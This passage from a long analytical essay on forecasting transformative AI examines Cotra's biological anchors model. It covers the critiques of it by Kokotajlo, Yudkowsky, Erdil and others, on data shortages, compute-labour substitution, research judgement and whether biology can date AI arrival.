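Kokotajlo also argued that Cotra's model already allows for a shortage of data. She had reserved 10 per cent of her probability for the case where even the evolution anchor is too low, and he read about half of that as covering missing data or environments. Anyone more worried about data could raise the 10 per cent to 25 in her spreadsheet. If the weights on the other anchors are reduced in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from almost 80 per cent to about 66, and the median moves from 2052 to about 2064.

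This works for a mild shortage because a developer can make up for missing text with a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives how much larger the network must be. Llama 3.1 has about 4×10^11 parameters, and its training computation implies roughly 17 trillion tokens of text. The table shows what it would take to reach the same error with less text.

| Text available | Size of network needed | Training computation needed |
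|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1× | 1× |
| Half | 4× | 2× |
| A quarter | about 200× | about 50× |
| An eighth | no network is large enough | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the error from having too little text is already larger than Llama's error from text and size together.

Cotra's method can estimate when someone could afford a training run whose cost has doubled, or even risen fiftyfold, but not when data that computing power cannot replace will become available. Moving probability into the reserve expresses doubt that transformative AI will arrive this century, but the model has no trend for the supply of training tasks as it does for the price of chips. For severe data shortages, Kokotajlo's reply therefore preserves the model's probabilities but not its dates. It also removes the link with biology, since the number of synapses in a brain has no bearing on how many graded research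 projects a company can arrange. Kokotajlo agreed that a better version of the model would represent data separately.

### The supply of text

Cotra's short-horizon median implies about 22 trillion training attempts. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist estimated that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, a seventh as many. Developers soon found more, and in 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by earlier Qwen models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

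The largest text collections have passed 22 trillion tokens, but a token is much shorter than one of Cotra's attempts. Her median attempt lasts 32 seconds, in which a person reads about 130 tokens. If every attempt needed fresh text, 22 trillion attempts would use about 2,800 trillion tokens, nine times Epoch AI's central estimate of the available text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized network would need 6,000 trillion tokens.

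A smaller network would avoid the problem for a while. By the same rule, 300 trillion tokens are the right amount for a network of 1.5×10^13 parameters, which would take about 3×10^28 FLOP to train. This is about 30 times the hypothetical run of 10^27 FLOP considered earlier, and about a third of the limit Crox expects energy to set. If training runs keep growing, text and electricity will run short at about the same time.

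Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: quantity (more text of the same kind), quality (better demonstrations of skills already in the data) and coverage (skills missing from the data). For example, the data may include an analyst's finished spreadsheet but not the steps taken to build it, which is a gap in coverage. Limits on quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger text-prediction runs.

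Synthetic data, which AI models write, helps with some of this, but training on it alone often works less well than training on a mixture that includes human writing. New subjects are also hard to teach. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and pieces of code, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invents an equally important design, a handful of AI-written papers will not teach it to the next model nearly as well.

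Synthetic data is most useful where a program can check the result. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a proof checker discards every faulty attempt, so the remaining proofs can be better than anything in the original data. Forethought expects that AI will have to produce more of its data this way once it surpasses the experts it learns from. Forethought argues that this extra work would slow every later step by a similar proportion, so progress could still accelerate, though from a slower start.

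### Graded attempts at real work

A reinforcement-learning environment is a task that a model can attempt repeatedly and a way to grade the result. Developers now pay skilled people to build environments and record demonstrations. In Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. The start-up Mechanize turns existing software into tasks by asking a model to rebuild it.

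A rough estimate suggests that good training environments can cost more than the computing. If an expert needs two weeks (80 hours) at $150 an hour to build one, 10,000 environments cost $120 million. If a model with 3×10^12 parameters then makes 100 attempts at each, using a million tokens per attempt, the computing takes about 2.4×10^25 FLOP. That would cost $40 million at the price implied by Meta's rental costs in 2024. Both amounts are small compared with the budgets of the leading developers, so on these assumptions the cost of environments would not be an obstacle.

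The sum would be far too low if skills do not carry over from one environment to another. Forethought thinks such transfer is still fairly limited. If it stays limited, automating AI research could require separate data for most parts of a varied job, either from recordings of researchers' screens or from environments that cover the whole range of their work. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* similarly argues that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, overlooks a possible shortage of long-form data suitable for training a model to reason over long periods.

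The best evidence against the view that training set-ups hold progress back more than computing power is Redwood Research's finding that AI completes software projects much larger than the tasks developers can afford to train it on, though so far this applies mainly to work that is easy to check. Money also helps less when feedback takes time. A company can pay for a thousand drug trials at once, but it still has to wait to see whether the patients recover.

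Forethought expects the data problem to shrink once AI has automated AI research, because the AI systems doing the research would invent learning methods that need as little data as people do. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give a model more than 300 years of experience in that occupation. Forethought cites AlphaZero and the transformer as evidence that a learning method invented for one kind of task will work on others. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, and researchers designed the transformer for text but now also use it for images, sound and robots. These examples are famous partly because they worked, so a fair test would also count the methods that never spread beyond their first use.

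Companies might refuse to share records that give them an advantage over their competitors. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay more for those records than they would ever earn their owner, or could train a separate model that only the owner may use. It estimates that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion in AI research, and that data shortages would probably not double the length of the explosion.

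All of this begins only after AI has automated AI research, and AI has to reach that point with today's methods, which need a lot of data. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data might delay that step significantly. This possible delay matters more for Cotra's date than the optimism about what follows.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI laboratories often devote a large part of their computing to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 went to research and development, and that only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training of released models. Cotra counts only the final training run, so if every tenfold increase in the size of that run also requires ten times as much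 computing for experiments, a developer needs a much larger budget than she calculates.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Davidson's formula for combining automated and human tasks works here too, with a weight for each input:

Research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is human or AI research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

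In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a case with ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labour and computing have equal weight and both start at 1, making labour unlimited while computing stays the same removes the labour term and raises research effort to 0.5^(−5), or 32. Davidson rounds this to 30. The table applies the same calculation to other values of σ.

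| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The lowest and highest values come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. They checked how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price falls by 1 per cent and laboratories use 2 per cent more computing per employee in response, σ is about 2.

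Measured this way, σ came to 2.58, so labour and computing power can easily replace each other. But useful experiments may have to get larger as models do, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a laboratory could run. Such experiments have become more expensive even though each FLOP has become cheaper. This time σ came to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

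The data are too weak to decide between the two analyses. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The second analysis therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run was constant. The first result is also fragile, falling from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They also point out that if the first analysis were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed its result, but the result changed completely. That somewhat favours the second analysis, as does Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the benefits of the most important past inventions grew with scale.

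Anthropic's figures allow another rough estimate of σ. If labour and computing have equal weights and computing stays fixed, a 12-fold rise in staff productivity that speeds up progress only 1.7-fold implies a σ a little below 0.5. The true σ could be higher, because staff may overestimate their own productivity and some of their recent work will only affect later models. Still, the estimate is consistent with the view that experiments hold researchers back.

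The formula is unreliable far from present conditions. With σ at 0.83, it implies that a fixed group of researchers could never become more than 32 times as effective, however much computing power they had. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of that increase was wasted.

If computing power and research labour are poor substitutes for each other (a low σ), a sudden acceleration on existing computers is less likely, but Cotra's assumption that progress depends on computing power is better supported. A low σ would count against her assumption if researchers were the scarce input, because adding computers would then achieve little. AI is making a shortage of researchers less likely by supplying research labour.

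Tadepalli models how much labour AI can supply on a fixed number of chips, leaving out computing for experiments and training. In the model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the computing needed to run it falls quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, though he warns that this share is not a probability. The second condition is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations.

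### Research judgement

Tadepalli also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, millions of AI researchers with poor judgement may not match one with good judgement. Good judgement is also hard to teach because, as Forethought notes, there is plenty of data on programming but much less that demonstrates research taste.

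*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on one part of research work, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The best model agreed with experts on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

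With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent is about plus or minus 10 points. The best model may have been barely better than chance, and the lower scores in November don't show that judgement got worse. But the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, and if judgement had improved nearly as fast, the test would probably have shown it. The result fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's method of extrapolating recent growth in research judgement, which produced a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027.

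Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, because people also disagree with the expert labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and a proposal that experts like may fail. The only sure way to grade a choice between two projects is to carry out both, which is too slow and expensive to do millions of times. Judgement is therefore a clear example of a skill that developers lack graded attempts for.

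AI with poor judgement can still make progress by trying more ideas and keeping those that work. If it has to test ten ideas to find one that a good researcher would have picked first, it needs ten times as many experiments, and therefore more computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar argument about data. Trial and error works well for ideas that a laboratory can test with little computing power, but poorly for those that only a full-sized training run can test.

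One reader of Forethought's article argued that researchers in a fast-moving field have to keep updating their judgement from a few recent results, and that current models are bad at learning from so few examples. If the reader is right, research may not accelerate by itself until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do.

### Cases for a much later date

Ege Erdil made the best-known recent case that transformative AI is a long way off in an essay Epoch AI published in its newsletter in spring 2025. He did not expect AI to be able to do every remote job until around 2045. He doubted that automating AI research would cause a sudden acceleration, because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. He also argued that abstract reasoning is unusually easy for machines, while acting sensibly over long periods in unfamiliar surroundings is much harder and will need far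 more computing power and data.

Results since then support Erdil's distinction. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while an earlier Claude model's time horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled, which is more than a strict shortage of experiments would allow but much less than the productivity gains its staff report. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces much of the disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project to a single number in models of automated R&D, which has no historical precedent and cannot yet be measured.

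Shortages of computing power are among Erdil's main reasons for expecting a late date, so he does not really object to treating it as the bottleneck. He disagrees with people who forecast earlier dates about how much is still needed. He has also acted on his view of data by co-founding Mechanize, the company that builds training environments from software.

Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's model gives five arguments for later dates, one of which is that researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Davidson assumed that ten times as much research effort produces five times as much progress (10^0.7). Kannegieter lowered the exponent to 0.1, which means ten times the effort produces only 1.26 times the progress. This change delays full automation by about five years from the model's best guess of 2040, and by longer with more cautious inputs.

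The Anthropic figures are closer to an exponent of 0.1, extreme as that looks, than to Davidson's value. If a 12-fold rise in productivity makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the exponent is about 0.2. Some of the loss may come from a lack of computing power for experiments rather than from duplicated work, and the exponent does not separate the two. Even so, five years is a smaller correction than the one Crox made in the opposite direction by replacing Davidson's growth rates with measured ones.

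Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far more sceptical conclusion in 2023. They required AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and listed ten things that must all go right for it to arrive by 2043:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
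| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression (five steps) | 38% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4 per cent. This method is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do, but it is easy to underestimate how much one success helps the next. For example, if the right algorithms existed, AI could help design chips and robots, and investors would be eager to fund both.

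Their lowest estimate, for running costs, now looks too pessimistic. The price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, and for much of the work that models can already do it is far below $25 an hour. But raising that estimate to 90 per cent lifts the overall probability only to about 2 per cent, so a critic has to dispute several of the steps. The estimate for learning is harder to dismiss. Software can practise in a data centre at almost any speed, but a machine that has to practise in the physical world learns little faster than a person, unless thousands of copies can share their experience or a simulation can replace physical practice.

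## Whether biology can inform a date at all

The objections so far concern particular inputs, such as the brain's computing rate, how quickly methods improve or the supply of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole calculation. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that no number from biology, however carefully estimated, can help date transformative AI.

Yudkowsky compares computation with power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects transformative AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing watts only because nobody knows in detail how a brain computes or how the first transformative AI will.

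### Yudkowsky's argument step by step

The full argument runs as follows:

1. The arrival date depends on how much computing people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one at each level of knowledge.
2. Only the supply of computing makes a smooth graph. Nobody can measure the relevant knowledge, and nobody knows how the computing requirement falls as knowledge grows.
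3. Biology supplies a single data point, the computing that evolution needed with a method no engineer will copy.
4. Researchers rarely lose knowledge once they have it, so the cheapest known way to build a mind gets cheaper over time. A forecaster who works out the cost of today's cheapest way will predictably overestimate.
5. New methods will use computing in a different way. A forecaster cannot represent them by taking the old method and halving its cost every two or three years.
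6. The right response is to discard the estimate and expect about two years' warning at most. Wider error bars would only keep people's attention on a number unconnected with the answer.

Step 4 has a precedent. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody online calculated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. He thought the figure absurdly high. He expected researchers to find a method that took far less computation than repeating evolution, though he did not foresee that they would soon train deep networks by gradient descent, the method of many small corrections behind nearly all of today's AI.

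Steps 4 and 6 do not fit together well. If the estimate is predictably too high, it does contain information, because it implies that the true date is probably earlier. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy make this objection and admits that it has some force. He then separates his claim that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date from his expectation, held on other grounds, that AI will arrive sooner than Cotra thinks.

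Expecting an early date needs its own support, because a new method can also require more computing. Astral Codex Ten points out that deep learning takes far more computing than the programs forecasters had in mind in the 1980s, and that those forecasters erred by expecting AI too soon. Yudkowsky answers with a rough biological argument of his own. He suggests that people in 1960 knew so little that, even with unlimited computing, the least computationally demanding way to build a mind might have been to rerun evolution. Gradient descent cut the computing required by about ten orders of magnitude, and further knowledge should keep moving it towards the amount needed to run a single brain. He offers this argument only to people who insist on using biology.

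### Measuring the wrong thing

Scott Alexander illustrates the worry in the same Astral Codex Ten essay with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist asks when ships will be as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. If the Moon is taken to be 350,000 metres across (a tenth of its real width), ships have to grow 1,750-fold, or double in length 10.8 times. At 18 years per doubling, they reach that size in 2052, the same year as Cotra's forecast. Alexander admits that he chose the numbers to produce this match.

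Karnofsky's reply to the comparison with watts also works against the comparison with ships. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI kept improving as it used more power, if it had begun to recognise images and speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and if there were no better measure. Computation meets these conditions, but ship length does not, because longer ships never got any closer to space.

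This is a good reason to measure computation, but a weaker reason to think that AI needs as much of it as the brain uses. A Victorian who had correctly chosen to measure speed would still have needed to know that leaving the Earth takes about 11 kilometres a second, and the Moon's orbital speed, about 1 kilometre a second, would have misled him.

### Moravec's forecast

The dispute over whether AI lacks computing power or ideas is at least fifty years old. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

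*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' hardware. In the exchange that followed (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson made an early version of Yudkowsky's objection. Some AI researchers blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, Hanson wrote, there was no particular reason to expect AI's abilities to keep pace with computing power.

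Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected human-level AI at about the same time, and his failed prediction shows that even an accurate hardware forecast is not enough to predict when such AI will arrive.

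Several commenters thought this unfair to Moravec. Christiano quotes him as expecting the necessary computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and reads the forecast as covering the whole period between those dates. Another commenter cites a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. In a later Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

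Karnofsky defends Moravec's 1988 forecast even if Moravec meant 2010 to 2020. Most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere near, and Karnofsky thinks a date a few decades away was impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build. If Moravec meant 2028, the forecast looks better still, because that year is close to the AI Futures Project's latest dates.

If AI does arrive around 2028, it would be an awkward success for Cotra's method, because Moravec's cruder calculation will have come closer than hers. Moravec ignored the computation needed for training. Cotra included it, and her date was about twenty years later. One good date from an argument with such a large omission could easily be luck, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would say.

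### Always thirty years away

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2050, fits exactly. Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters with many uncertain inputs settle on values that produce a reasonable-sounding answer.

Past forecasts fit the law only loosely. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote "within thirty years" in 1993, but he knew the law and may have been joking. By Alexander's count, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each chose a date 22 years ahead. A line that Matthew Barnett fitted to a collection of past predictions implied a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out predicted dates after 2100, the median wait was 25 years.

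A better test is to follow the same forecasters over time, because under Platt's law their dates should move a year later every year. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 within two years, which cut the wait from 30 years to 18. In 2021, Karnofsky gave even odds by 2060. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he gave better than even odds by about 2031. Platt's law may have influenced the original number, but it doesn't describe their later forecasts. The size of the changes does suggest the first medians were fragile.

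### Testing the forecast on the past

Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's treatment of better methods to the history of AI. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, two years of progress are worth a factor of about two, and ten years a factor of 10 to 32. He used 8 to 16 for the longer period. On those figures, he argued, two things should have been possible:

- A language model of a design older than the transformer, using no technique invented after 2017, could match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice GPT-2's computation.
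- A program using only the methods of 2006 could play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation.

He found neither believable. In 2006, adding layers to a neural network usually stopped it from learning. Netflix was offering $1 million for better predictions of how its customers would rate films, and the leading entry of 2007 averaged the answers of 107 models. Its designers combined models because nobody knew how to get better results by training one much larger model.

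Later evidence mostly supports him. Gundlach and colleagues tested an older language-model design and found that it needed far more extra computation than these figures allow. Hernandez and Brown guess that the same was true of an earlier game-playing system compared with AlphaGo.

Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that she had meant something different by the computation requirement for a given year. She had imagined a large team of good researchers with two to five years to work and as much computing as their budget could buy, who could invent methods along the way. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models somewhat early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, but she was not sure of the ratios. Her definition meets Yudkowsky's objection, but it also makes her rate very hard to test, because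 nobody can find out what such a team would have invented in 2006.

Christiano compared hardware and software progress in computer chess, a comparison that people can run. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A competitor with modern software could have won with about 50 times less computing, and one with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore seems more important. But software matters more if the aim is to play as well as a program from 2015, because the old programs gain so little from extra computing that they never reach that level.

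Mark Xu, another commenter, generalized from such cases that each method improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that a new method helps mainly by raising that point. If researchers usually find the next method soon after they have enough computing power to use it, computing power is still a good guide to progress. Carl Shulman added that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters should focus mostly on computing power.

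Vanessa Kosoy accepted that a biological figure might be an upper limit on the computing needed, because researchers with as much computing as nature used should be able to do at least as well. She did not see how this argument supported the anchors based on brain-sized networks, because the methods of 2020 might stop improving before networks got that large, and their replacements could need a very different amount of computing.

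### The forecast as an upper bound

Karnofsky's main reply, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that Yudkowsky has misunderstood the forecast's purpose. Karnofsky agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks. He uses the forecast as a soft upper bound, a date by which one expensive route should be affordable, so that AI is likely to arrive by that route or a cheaper one. The better methods Yudkowsky expects would bring AI sooner, which is consistent with an upper bound. Cotra had made the same point in her draft.

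An upper bound on the date is a lower bound on the probability:

P(arrival by year t) ≥ P(route affordable by t) × P(route works, if affordable)

For the route to work, developers must also have the data and training tasks it needs, and must choose to take it. Karnofsky combined the bound with his own judgement about how much researchers could solve in the time available:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability (2021) | Range he could sympathise with |
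|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He would have been mildly surprised if transformative AI did not arrive by 2060. On most subjects he would take that to mean a 60 to 65 per cent chance of arrival by then, but he lowered it to 50 per cent because he thought the burden of proof was on people who expected something so dramatic.

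Yudkowsky answers that the bound assumes the route works at all. Cotra's 50 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2052 includes her 90 per cent confidence that training would succeed with no more computation than the evolution anchor. If a sceptic lowers that confidence to one third and changes nothing else, the bound for 2052 falls to 0.5 × 0.33 / 0.9, or about 18 per cent. The sceptic could accept that bound and still expect AI next century.

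Calling the forecast an upper bound also makes it less useful. A bound of 2050 is correct whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2049, and people need very different plans for those two years. The bound was most useful for countering the view, still common in 2020, that transformative AI was more than a century away. But Cotra also used 2050 as her median, which is about twenty years too late by most current forecasts, even if the bound holds.

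### Did GPT models level off?

Yudkowsky doubted that the route worked because he suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He suspected it would behave as he imagined GPT-4 would, "but not much better".

Yudkowsky's prediction of what language models would achieve was clearly wrong, because they have gone far beyond it. METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

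The prediction is harder to judge as a claim about size alone, because developers also changed the training, supplementing text prediction with human ratings and rewards for correct solutions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5's time horizon is 45 times GPT-4's, so most of the gain cannot have come from a larger training run.

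GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning come closer to isolating what the network itself can do. Its time horizon under that condition was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 4 minutes for GPT-4. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the network alone can now handle tasks several times longer. GPT-6 Astra also had the newer kinds of training, so its size still cannot explain the whole gain.

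Nobody has trained a GPT-3-style network with 3×10^14 parameters on text alone, so the strict prediction remains untested. But Yudkowsky used the prediction to argue that nobody could know what a given amount of computing would produce. In practice, when returns from text prediction became less attractive, developers found additions to text prediction within a few years that kept the same networks improving.

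### Do reasoning models count as the predicted shift?

If those additions are the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind, he was right about how AI would progress, though wrong about levelling off. Alexander thinks they are not. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, he treats the arrival of reasoning models as too small a change to upset Cotra's model.

Alexander does credit Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI before 2050. Either deep learning would pay off early, or researchers would have decades in which to find something better. If a is the probability that known methods succeed by some year, and b is the probability that a new method succeeds by then if they do not, the combined probability is:

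1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that existing methods produce transformative AI by a given date, and an independent 30 per cent chance that a new method does. The chance that at least one of them does is then 65 per cent. Cotra's calculation estimates only the first chance. Alexander thinks deep learning succeeded early, so the new method was not needed.

A critic of the retrospective replied on LessWrong that reasoning models are exactly what Yudkowsky described. Each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers made up the difference by having models compute more each time they answer. Cotra's formula omits this because it counts only training computation.

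One reader partly defended Cotra, arguing that longer thinking and reinforcement learning supplied about two years of progress almost for free but cannot keep doing so. Letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, and reinforcement learning is far less efficient than text prediction. The cost argument has weakened, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, but the inefficiency of reinforcement learning is still a problem.

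Whether reasoning models count depends on how large a shift Yudkowsky meant, and his essay supports two answers. In one passage he sets a low threshold, saying that even an improved form of mixture-of-experts, a technique that runs only part of a network at a time, would upset Cotra's calculation if it saved more computation than her assumed halving every two years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that learning to reason at length is worth a tenfold increase in training computation. At Cotra's rates, a tenfold saving takes 7 to 10 years, so reasoning models easily meet this threshold.

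A tenfold saving is only about two years' progress at the threefold yearly rate that researchers have since measured, and it covers one of the 11 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon requirement. Alexander is right that such a change is small relative to the whole forecast, but Cotra's slow, steady rate did not allow for it, as the critic says.

Elsewhere Yudkowsky gives examples of much larger changes, such as the move from chess programs that search through possible moves to networks that learn from millions of examples. Reasoning models are still large networks that developers train by gradient descent in a separate phase before use, so they are not a change of that kind. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected AI to learn while it was thinking, and today's models mostly do not.

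### The December 2025 exchange

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had used invalid reasoning to reach its beliefs about AI timelines and had let those beliefs guide its funding. He asked readers for evidence against this account, and wrote that forecasters in 2020 would have done better to say "I don't know".

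Shah defended forecasts based on computing as the best of a bad set of methods. He said that people had tried comparing natural and human-made things in a few cases where they knew the answer, and that it had more or less worked. He agreed that the argument was a bit crazy in absolute terms.

Another participant asked why an argument like that should change anyone's mind much, since describing an unlikely theory in detail does not make it more likely, even if it is the most detailed theory available. Shah replied that he gave Cotra's framework a medium chance of being a good way to think about the problem, and that someone who starts out knowing almost nothing can learn a lot from the first weak piece of evidence.

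Critics and defenders disagree about how likely the biological forecast is to be sound. Suppose that everything else a person knows implies a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050, and that the forecast implies 50 per cent. Someone who gives the forecast a 10 per cent chance of being sound should raise their estimate to 23 per cent, while someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should raise theirs to 35 per cent.

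Yudkowsky had already objected to one argument for giving the forecast extra weight. A character in his 2021 essay insists that anyone who might be wrong should move towards Open Philanthropy's dates, because its probabilities are more spread out and therefore more modest. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now would be even more spread out, yet would imply near certainty that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years. He argues that people who doubt their own reasoning have reason to return to what they believed before, which need not be a later date.

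Kokotajlo's experience with the model is evidence for both sides. He set each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought most likely and got a median of about 2030. A critic in the discussion said that a method that can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well looked like a way of finding numbers to fit an intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that they still play a central part. He found the spreadsheet useful for working out what his other beliefs implied, but the early date came from inputs he chose himself.

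Another commenter compared the model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy. Early estimates ranged from 1,000 to 100 million, and the problem was the inputs rather than the equation.

The LessWrong critic described the same problem in terms of errors. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or nearly five. That is good enough for many purposes, but only if every guess is roughly right. If one guess is of an irrelevant quantity, accuracy in the other four does not help. A commenter there recalled having a similar problem in 2015 when forecasting demand for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter left the number out and described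 how to respond to different events.

Karnofsky defended the forecast as a basis for decisions. He wrote that a 10 to 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent work, and that he knew of very few people who had made equally specific predictions that turned out better. This partly answers Yudkowsky, who had avoided giving a median, since a forecast without a year is harder to prove wrong but less useful for planning.

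### What would prove each side wrong

A participant in the December exchange tried to compare Yudkowsky's timeline with Cotra's anyway. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made a half-serious bet at even odds that AI would end the world by 2030, and in 2022 he had joked that a child conceived then might not live to see kindergarten. The participant took these to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. That date will prove closer than Cotra's if AI powerful enough to replace humanity arrives before 2037, which the participant thought slightly more likely than not.

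The date when AI arrives cannot by itself settle the dispute over method. Yudkowsky wrote that AI arriving by 2040 would come by a route nobody knew in 2021, but that AI arriving by 2025 might use known methods. An early success for today's networks would therefore not be strong evidence against him. Success after 2040 with networks and training much like those of 2020 would be stronger evidence, as would an arrival after 2050, since he called Cotra's date too late.

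His claim that biology is irrelevant is harder to refute. Cotra's anchors cover 13 orders of magnitude, so almost any amount of training computation will be near one of them. Stronger evidence against his claim would be if AI clearly failed to automate research with less training computation than the medium-horizon requirement, then succeeded with an amount close to it.

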